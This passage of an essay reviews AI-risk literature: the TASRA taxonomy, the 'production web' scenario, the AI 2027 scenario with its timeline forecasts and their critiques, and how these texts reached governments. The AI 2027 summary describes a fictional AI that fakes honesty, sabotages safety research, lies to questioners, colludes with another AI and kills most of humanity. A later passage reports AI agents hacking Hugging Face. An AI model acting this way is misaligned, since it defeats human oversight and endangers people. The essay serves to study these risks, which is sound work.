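The third step is doubtful because, if X-corp's managers sincerely believed the auditors, they did not expect harm, and the type changes to "worse than expected". Critch and Russell classify a very similar story under that type, in which software for mediating between governments makes them dependent on it. The two programs behave in much the same way, so the classification depends on what people knew. Courts have to make a similar distinction between negligence and recklessness, which often takes a trial.

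### Is the taxonomy exhaustive?

Logically, it is. Call the five "yes" answers *U* (unified), *M* (major impact expected), *R* (risk expected), *H* (harm intended) and *S* (state), and write ¬ for "not". The six types are

¬*U*
*U* and ¬*M*
*U*, *M* and ¬*R*
*U*, *M*, *R* and ¬*H*
*U*, *M*, *R*, *H* and ¬*S*
*U*, *M*, *R*, *H* and *S*

Every case falls into exactly one category, as long as each question has a yes or no answer. Critch and Russell knew that questions about a creator's intentions might have no answer if there were many creators, and they describe the diffusion of responsibility category as a hedge against this. Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy missed such cases because it assumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Finding that gap is the best evidence that it was useful to aim for an exhaustive taxonomy.

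An exhaustive taxonomy is also easy to construct, as Critch and Russell admit. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every disaster without teaching anyone anything about them.

TASRA's decision tree classifies some cases oddly. If someone writes a malicious program to annoy a rival, and it unexpectedly spreads and shuts down hospitals around the world, the case counts as "bigger than expected", alongside honest laboratory accidents. The creator intended harm, but the question of whether a major impact was expected comes before the question of intent.

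Misuse by outsiders is harder to classify. Critch and Russell's example of criminal weaponization is someone modifying delivery-drone software so that the drones carry explosives. But the tree is about the creators, and the people who wrote the software wanted to deliver parcels. The case fits the criminal category only if the attacker counts as a creator. Otherwise it belongs in one of the categories for unintended harm, depending on what the programmers expected.

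The category for diffuse responsibility could also grow very large. Most AI systems combine code, data and chips from many organisations, so almost any company could argue that no single group was accountable.

### The production web under two schemes

TASRA's longest story begins with software that helps managers make decisions and later replaces them. Companies that keep human workers fail because they can't match the prices of automated ones. Automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade mainly with each other, until this "production web" needs nothing from people. By the time people realise that it is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on it for their basic needs.

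Critch and Russell's scheme classifies this scenario as diffusion of responsibility and stops at the first question. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* sorts risks into four sources. By that scheme, the scenario starts as an AI race, because competition forces companies to automate. It also involves rogue AIs, because the companies' objectives, copied from human business leaders, come to conflict with human survival.

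The four sources explain the disaster better than the accountability scheme does. They show why sensible managers would give up control and point to rules that bind every competitor. But the accountability scheme shows that inspecting companies one at a time might not help, since each could pass. Critch and Russell compare this to lead in food, which can damage people's minds even if no single meal contains enough to notice. They want an institution that monitors how algorithms interact across the economy and checks whether people could still shut them down.

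In the best ending, people shut the web down, but doing so causes decades of economic disruption. If they could have shut it down all along, it was never prepotent, however much damage it did. Critch and Krueger had noticed that humanity might be able to save itself at every point and never do so, but they set that case aside. It deserves more attention because, according to the Future of Life Institute's notes on an interview about ARCHES, Critch considered side effects of competition among many AIs and their owners the most likely source of existential risk.

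### Publication and later use

Neither survey seems to have a journal or conference version. The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced ARCHES on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020). On his page for the report, *ARCHES* (2020), Critch asks people to cite it as a preprint and calls it "very far from an authoritative or final statement". The report acknowledges eight people for editorial feedback and another 18 for conversations of at least three hours each.

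ARCHES quotes computer scientists who wanted peer reviewers to make authors discuss the possible harms of their work. Critch and Krueger discussed such harms in their own work even though no reviewer required it.

When TASRA came out, Critch (2023) called it an "arXiv draft" in a forum post also titled *TASRA*. He wrote it partly because the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio had asked for more concrete accounts of how AI could go wrong. He doesn't say in the post or on his page for ARCHES where, if anywhere, he meant to publish the surveys formally.

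Other researchers have mostly used TASRA as one classification among many. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of such classifications, lists it as a preprint, and *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) cites it alongside *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The published version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 sources. It sorts causes by whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release, but not by whether the creators acted together.

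Critch has since changed the scheme. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or nearly all people. It separates unintentional killing from killing intended by states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. This fixes an important omission in TASRA, which has no place for an AI's own intentions. But a scenario goes into the first category it fits, and AI comes last. If an AI tricked two countries into a war that killed everyone, the scenario would be classified under states.

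Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists both TASRA and the four-source scheme among many overviews and finds their categories "fairly subjective". Chin instead describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether it is intentional and whether it involves one AI or several. These allow 192 combinations, but rating a risk still takes judgement. For example, Chin rates chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, which is strange because a pandemic would spread to many other people.

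## AI 2027, a scenario published on its own website

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) dated almost every event in *AI 2027*, from the first clumsy AI assistants in 2025 to the death of nearly everyone in 2030, whereas the stories in TASRA have no dates. They released it on 3 April 2025 on a website built for it, with research supplements on questions such as when AI will automate coding. They did not submit it to a journal, a conference or arXiv, so nobody outside the team had to approve it.

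Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. He and co-author Eli Lifland had reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk much higher than Carlsmith did. Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by RAND, though the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises were far less worried than he is. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story.

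Kokotajlo had written an earlier, shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports.

### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research, and uses each one to build the next. The table shows how much faster its methods improve than they would without AI. (Better methods account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest.)

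| Date | System | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which codes better than any human | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Improved Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human | 50 times |

In February 2027 China steals Agent-2. From then on, OpenBrain can justify almost any risk by pointing to a Chinese rival only months behind.

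Earlier systems reason in written English. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which carry perhaps a thousand times more information but which people can't read. By September, Agent-4 is very good at looking honest, because its training could reward only the kinds of honesty that people could check. Researchers then notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.

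The scenario's outcome depends a lot on the AIs' reasoning being unreadable. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs that automate research still thought mostly in honest English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

In October 2027 a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The successor becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials and persuades the US military to build up its weapons. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that is really a deal between themselves. A year later, the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

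In the "slowdown" ending, two votes go the other way. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts and stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely. When the experts question isolated copies, the copies tell contradictory lies, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a new model that thinks in English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. The President merges OpenBrain's American competitors into it to protect its lead. Humans stay in control, but that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials.

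Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, considering it the more plausible of the two, and recommend neither ending. Unlike Carlsmith, who gave probabilities for his premises, they give none for the steps of their story. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific story is valuable even if that story is unlikely.

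### Checks before publication

The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played the parts of governments and companies and decided what to do as AI advanced. According to the AI 2027 website's team page, hundreds of people took part. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

More people gave feedback on AI 2027 than any journal would consult, but some of them read only parts of the text. Their objections aren't public, unlike those of the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The website displays a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, who wrote that nobody has a crystal ball but that such scenarios can help people notice important questions.

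The exercises were a reasonable way to explore how governments might react to very capable AI, but they could not show when it would arrive. For that, the scenario relied on a forecasting model. The team also asked forecasters from a company called FutureSearch for their own estimates and published these next to its own, although FutureSearch's predicted dates were several years later.

### From the length of tasks to a date

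In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a company would have a "superhuman coder". With such a system, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly AI would reach it.

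| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time for it to double | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 4 months |
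| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months |

Most of these figures are the middle of a range, and some ranges are very wide. Lifland's range for the required time horizon goes from one month to 1,200 years. A computer simulation picks a value for each input at random, works out the resulting date and repeats this thousands of times. It also speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. The model's forecast is the median of these dates.

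Lifland put more weight on another method. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that AI seemed likely to master in 2026, and adds time for skills the tasks don't test, such as handling huge amounts of existing code or working without feedback. Lifland's median guesses for these additions total about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and the FutureSearch forecasters' guesses total about 75.

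| Median year for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | none given |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. That year was among the most likely in every model, but all three overall medians were later. The title does not show this, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page of AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

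### A curve that reaches infinity

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June, was the most detailed criticism of the model. The pseudonymous writer, a computational physicist, claims no expertise in AI but is used to checking models, and this one had only about 300 lines of code.

One of titotal's main targets was the assumption that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, *n* doublings take

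4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by December 2028, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The next table uses Lifland's target of 10 working years (20,000 hours) and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
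|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 thousandths of a second | 32.2 | 145 months | 43 months |

Lifland used a clearly flawed curve in 45% of the simulated futures. It implies that an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a tiny fraction of a second would become a superhuman coder just over six months later than the best model of 2025.

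Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons for expecting progress to speed up. For people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems easier than going from one-day to two-day ones. METR had also found that time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. But the faster trend came from only a few data points, and neither reason explains why the figure should be 10%.

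Lifland answered the problem with the starting point by saying that the chance of accelerating growth depends on where the model starts, so anyone who starts it with a much weaker AI should also lower that chance. This is a fair defence of the belief behind the model, but the original code did not include this rule, so users had to know to apply it.

Other readers mostly accepted the substance of titotal's critique. *The practical value of flawed models* says its author had earlier set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed how strange the curve was. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomed the critique, but argued that titotal went too far in places by demanding that every calculation and graph closely match past data.

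### What the authors changed and what they defended

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out. Afterwards, he and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for pointing them out. They defended their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and their decision to publish the model without polishing it further.

By then Lifland had revised the model, mostly in response to another reader, Peter Johnson. The new version made accelerating growth less likely at short time horizons and more likely at long ones. It also took better account of diminishing returns to research, which made the biggest difference. Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the time-horizon method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the RE-Bench method. titotal thought the revision dealt with some objections, but not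 most of them.

In December 2025 the authors disclosed an error in their model's code. In their example, research at the halfway point to a superhuman coder should have been 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The error had moved the median by about nine months. They also replaced a graph in the scenario because they had generated its main curve incorrectly, and they released a new model.

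The new model still used time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, and the answer can greatly change the forecast. They had conceded much of what titotal argued 14 months earlier, and now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

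### How the predictions compare with events

The scenario contained many predictions that people could check within a year, such as that agents would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July 2026, after more data became available. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

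The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. They averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February, and the median prediction was at 84%. They also reported these higher figures but considered them less informative.

The scenario was wrong to give OpenBrain a large lead. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project observed in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) that several companies were competing for first place, and it wrote a new story in which two competitors are only a month behind the leader. Hacking ability may have advanced faster than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team doesn't find until January 2027 that a model could probably break into other computers and copy itself there. OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face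 by mid-2026, though this doesn't show that they could have survived on their own.

### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

In 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lose all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for the whole research staff, and should take longer to build.

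| Forecast from | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The April 2026 figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount in that update. The forecasts changed more in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for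 an industry-wide pause.

Their most important evidence was a report by METR on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. It also guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. The speed-up due to AI is then

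1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. That can be true even if test scores are behind, because the scores don't measure how much AI speeds up the work of the people building it.

But the 1.7 is uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.1 and 2.5. The 80% is a guess, and the public report leaves out the evidence that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. The data also come from one company, though a leading one.

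The new forecast doesn't vindicate the 2025 model. Even the most aggressive version of that model's successor, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The authors returned to 2027 because of new evidence, and they had not yet worked out why their model had failed to predict it. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

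### Readers in government

The scenario reached people who work on policy quickly. Twelve days after its release, Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, which Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, introduced by noting how much attention it had already received. In mid-May, Kokotajlo explained it to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, whose transcript is Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. About a week later Douthat interviewed US Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read it. (In the slowdown ending, the Vice President wins the 2028 election.)

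Vance's own statement is good evidence that he read the scenario, but he didn't credit it with any decision. He already had firm views on AI policy. In February 2025 he had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*). Douthat set aside existential risk when he asked about AI's downsides, according to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. The newsletter *AI #117* praised Vance's thinking about AI and cited the episode as a reason to write essays, because someone like the vice president might read them.

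*AI 2027* recommends no policies, so it would be hard to trace a decision to it. The group left policy recommendations for later work, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it released in July 2026.

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, according to the list of posts on the AI Futures Project blog. His testimony is stronger evidence of political interest than a remark in an interview, but senators hear many witnesses whose advice they don't follow.

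## How the texts reached researchers and policymakers

The US vice president said he had read *AI 2027*, but few of the other texts reached a politician so directly. Most circulated mainly among people already working on or thinking about AI risk, and government reports later cited a few in their notes.

### A community with its own channels

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024) that people working on AI safety form an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on longtermism, existential risk studies, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Ahmed also presented the research at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

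To explain how the community sustains itself, Ahmed and colleagues analysed four of its activities:

- building a community online, through forums and career advice
- forecasting the future of AI
- writing research papers
- running prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues introduce the AI safety community through an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether AI is ethical. The student joins a reading group for books such as *Superintelligence*, follows debates on forums, and takes a job building language models at a tech company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues consider this close to a real career path. If they are right, a paper can reach people inside AI companies without going through a journal.

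Hendrycks and his co-authors serialised their survey on two forums, and superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises. Someone who finds a report on a forum may later cite it in a paper or recommend it to a student, which spreads it further.

The study describes how the community works but doesn't measure how many people read a particular text. It deliberately leaves out other groups, such as researchers who work on the present harms of AI, so it can't show that these channels are unusual. Computer scientists of all kinds, for instance, share preprints online. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study when describing a culture that it says drives much of today's research and policymaking. That influence is hard to establish by studying the community alone, because it depends on what outsiders did with the ideas.

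Courses are another channel. The Center for AI Safety's online course uses Hendrycks's textbook, which opens with a version of the survey. Because the survey came from the Center itself, its use in this course is weaker evidence of influence than adoption by other teachers would be.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. A text can become famous inside such an ecosystem and stay almost unknown elsewhere. Citations by outsiders are therefore better evidence of reach than popularity on a forum, but it can be hard to tell who is an outsider.

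*Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 preprint led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, defines extreme risks to include damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition also covers severe political disruption, such as people and governments losing power on a large scale, and cites Carlsmith's report on this point. The preprint is about how developers should test their models for dangerous abilities, so Carlsmith's idea of disempowerment had reached a practical discussion at a leading lab.

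Two of Shevlane's co-authors, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, had reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Commissioned review may therefore have helped to spread the report as well as check it, because it gave well-connected researchers a reason to read a long document closely. They didn't have to agree with the report to find it useful, and Garfinkel and Kokotajlo had disagreed with it in opposite directions.

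### How the MIT repository chose its sources

*The AI Risk Repository*, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, is a good place to look for wider use of these overviews because its team searched systematically for classifications of AI risk. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers, including arXiv. These searches, along with a search of references and citations, produced 17,288 records.

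Two researchers screened titles and abstracts with software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records to the top. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones no longer seemed to appear. One test for stopping was whether the software had found four key papers the team already knew, including TASRA, by Critch and Russell. TASRA's place in the repository therefore doesn't show that a search would have found it if the team hadn't already known about it.

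The search led to 21 of the 74 documents now in the repository. The team found another 13 by following references and citations. The other 40 came from recommendations, some from authors whose work the team had already included. Recommendations are a sensible way to find missing work, but they favour documents that people in the field already know.

| Type of document | Number in the repository |
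|---|---|
| Preprints | 26 |
| Peer-reviewed articles | 25 |
| Reports | 15 |
| Conference papers | 8 |

Preprints and reports make up 41 of the 74 texts, or 55%. They include TASRA, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The team did not require peer review, but it excluded book chapters because a trial search suggested that they would add a lot of screening and few relevant results. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* could therefore qualify as a preprint, but the later version in Hendrycks's textbook could not.

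The team would probably have excluded Carlsmith's report from the database for a different reason. They wanted classifications that cover many kinds of risk, and they excluded documents about only one kind. A careful, detailed argument about a single danger is therefore less likely to enter such a database than a short list of many dangers.

By November 2025 the survey had 225 citations on Google Scholar, making it the ninth most cited document in *The AI risk repository*. Ten of the top twenty are preprints. The most cited, with 1,106 citations, is a 2021 DeepMind preprint on the harms of language models. A related conference paper that DeepMind researchers published a year later has 668. Classifications of AI risks can become well known as preprints, and the texts on catastrophic risk are not unusual in having done so.

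The repository's labels for publication type need checking, because it lists Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy as a journal article among its highly cited documents but correctly as a workshop paper in its references.

The team used the 74 documents to build two new classifications, one of causes and one of types of harm. It started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy for the first and DeepMind's conference paper for the second. It did not start from TASRA's scheme or the survey's. For each classification, the team tried to fit risks from the database into the existing scheme and changed the scheme when they didn't fit. The categories were stable after three rounds.

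The texts may have influenced what the team added. DeepMind's scheme had no good place for competition between developers or for AI systems that pursue their own goals, both of which the survey discusses at length. The team created categories for these topics but doesn't credit the additions to any one document.

Critch and Krueger's concern about interactions between many AI systems had spread less widely. Only 7% of the documents in the repository cover risks of this kind, although most came out after their 2020 report.

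The journal *Patterns* published a paper on the repository in 2026, so a peer-reviewed article now catalogues risks from dozens of unreviewed texts. Reviewers of such a paper would mainly judge how the team collected and sorted the risks. The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, and a text's inclusion isn't evidence that its argument is right. But the team suggests that companies use the categories as a checklist and that regulators use them to make vague terms like "high-risk" more precise. A company could therefore check for a danger taken from a preprint that nobody there has read.

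### The UK government's paper on frontier AI

The UK Government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper on the abilities and risks of the most advanced AI systems. It came out in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Its 279 notes cite two of the texts.

| Text | Cited? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Yes | Building safe AI systems, testing their safety and understanding their decisions are long-standing technical challenges |
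| Carlsmith's report | Yes | A system that consistently pursues its goals might be disposed to reduce human control without being told to |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No | |
| Critch and Krueger's report | No | |
| *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | No | |
| Hendrycks's natural selection paper | No | |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | No | |
| TASRA | No | |

These notes may not cover everything that influenced the paper. The UK Government press release announcing it, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, mentions intelligence assessments among the paper's sources.

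The citation of *Unsolved Problems* is a general pointer. It introduces a passage on technical difficulties, and many other papers could have done the same job. Carlsmith's report has a more specific role, in an argument about why future AI systems might try to reduce human control:

1. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent AI systems from pursuing unintended goals.
2. Researchers have seen many examples of such goals in the lab.
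3. Many unintended goals would be easier to achieve if humans had less control.
4. Future systems may consistently act to advance their goals, so one might be disposed to reduce human control.

The paper cites *Superintelligence* for the third step, and Carlsmith and a paper by Richard Ngo for the fourth, which covers much the same ground as instrumental convergence in Carlsmith's report. But it doesn't adopt his six premises or any of his probabilities. According to the paper, such a system would also need to be able to overcome people's countermeasures, experts strongly disagree about the danger, and some researchers doubt whether anyone can assess scenarios like this at all. The paper doesn't mention how widely Carlsmith's own reviewers had disagreed about the argument.

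The paper cites two online essays, one by Paul Christiano and one by Critch, for the idea that people might gradually hand control to AI. Critch's essay contains an early version of the production web story. TASRA develops that story further and had been on arXiv for four months, but the government's writers cited Critch's forum post instead. Evidently an idea could reach them without being posted to arXiv or peer reviewed.

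Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper, including Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. According to the acknowledgements, they "only provided comments for consideration". The government commissioned the review, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith, but named the reviewers without publishing their comments. The UK Government (2023) states on the paper's web page that the paper does not represent government policy.

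The paper doesn't mark which of its sources are unreviewed. Most notes give a title, an author and a year, so Carlsmith's report looks just like a journal article. Some notes cite work that hadn't yet appeared, such as a "forthcoming" report on AI and the life sciences, which readers couldn't check. A few notes show more care. One on surveys of AI researchers gives their response rates, 17% to 20%, and mentions that one of the surveys has been criticized for its response rate.

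*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, an annex from the Government Office for Science, gives readers more help with weak evidence than the main paper does. It notes that its example of an AI agent supposedly building an app by itself comes from an unverified blog. It also warns that AI developers run the most extensive tests of their own models, with limited peer review, and that early findings on productivity need replication. A similar note in the main paper could have identified Carlsmith's report as a funder's report with published reviews.

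### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed to support a more thorough assessment, chaired by Bengio. For *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) led a group of 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts.

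For the 2026 edition, specialists in each subject commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to the international panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. About 70 other people gave informal reviews.

Very few journal articles get this much scrutiny. But the writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to use, so the reviewers could not block publication. The report therefore went through commissioned review rather than peer review, although dozens of governments back it. Both editions are also on arXiv.

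Several people behind the texts took part. Mazeika was in the writing group for the 2025 edition, Stuart Russell was a senior adviser for both editions, and Hendrycks and Lifland were informal reviewers in 2026. Taking part let them raise their concerns without anyone having to cite their papers, but it doesn't show which of their comments the writers accepted.

The 2026 edition also presents scenarios and forecasts for AI, which draw on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Bengio and colleagues. Policymakers can evidently get scenarios from organisations with more official standing, even if *AI 2027* helped to interest people in them.

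### Testimony to legislators

Legislative hearings connect authors to officials more directly than a note in a report does. Kokotajlo's Senate testimony is the clearest example, though legislators may have wanted to hear from him for reasons other than a famous text, such as his time at OpenAI.

Papers can also draw on testimony, as TASRA did with Matheny's proposal. The UK paper cites Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony and his FAQ page as support for the claim that someone might deliberately give an AI system the goal of preserving itself. Legislators don't peer-review testimony, so a claim can move between papers and hearings several times without an independent check.

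### Citations, classifications and decisions

It's easy to show that officials and researchers cited some of the texts. A stronger form of influence would be for a text to supply the categories that other people use to think about the subject. The main categories in the official documents differ quite a lot from Hendrycks's:

| Document | Main categories of risk |
|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs |
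| UK discussion paper | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control |
| *International AI Safety Report*, both editions | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks |

All three have a category for deliberate misuse, but people writing about any dangerous technology would probably include one. Their other categories differ. The survey treats races between developers as a main source of risk, while the UK paper discusses them as a condition that worsens other risks. The international reports put loss of control under malfunctions, together with ordinary unreliability. Neither government-backed project seems to have taken its structure from the Hendrycks survey or from TASRA's questions about accountability.

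There is even less evidence that any text changed a decision. The UK paper concludes that more research is needed, and the international reports make no policy recommendations. Even if their writers had fully accepted one of the texts, someone else would still have had to turn its conclusion into a law or a budget.

Good evidence that a text changed a decision would be an official record naming it as a reason, or an official who changed position after reading it. Vance's remark about *AI 2027* doesn't meet this standard. A preprint can also influence policy without leaving such a record, since a minister's adviser might repeat its argument in a meeting and never cite it. But a newspaper column or a conversation with a scientist could influence policy in the same way, so the lack of a record is no reason to assume that the preprint was responsible.

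### Did the authors carry the texts?

Perhaps the texts got attention mainly because of who wrote them and who paid for the work. There were certainly many personal connections between the texts and the official documents:

| Person | Connection with the texts | Role in official documents |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Asked for accounts like those in TASRA; later endorsed Hendrycks's textbook and *AI 2027* | Reviewed the UK paper; chairs the international report |
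| Paul Christiano | Helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Reviewed the UK paper |
| Shane Legg | Commented on drafts of *Concrete Problems* | Contributed to the UK paper's annex |
| Stuart Russell | Co-wrote TASRA | Senior adviser to the international report |
| Mantas Mazeika | Co-wrote the survey and *X-Risk Analysis* | Wrote for the 2025 international report |
| Dan Hendrycks | Wrote or co-wrote five of the texts | Informal reviewer in 2026 |
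| Eli Lifland | Reviewed Carlsmith's report; co-wrote *AI 2027* | Informal reviewer in 2026 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Reviewed Carlsmith's report | Wrote for the 2025 international report; informal reviewer in 2026 |

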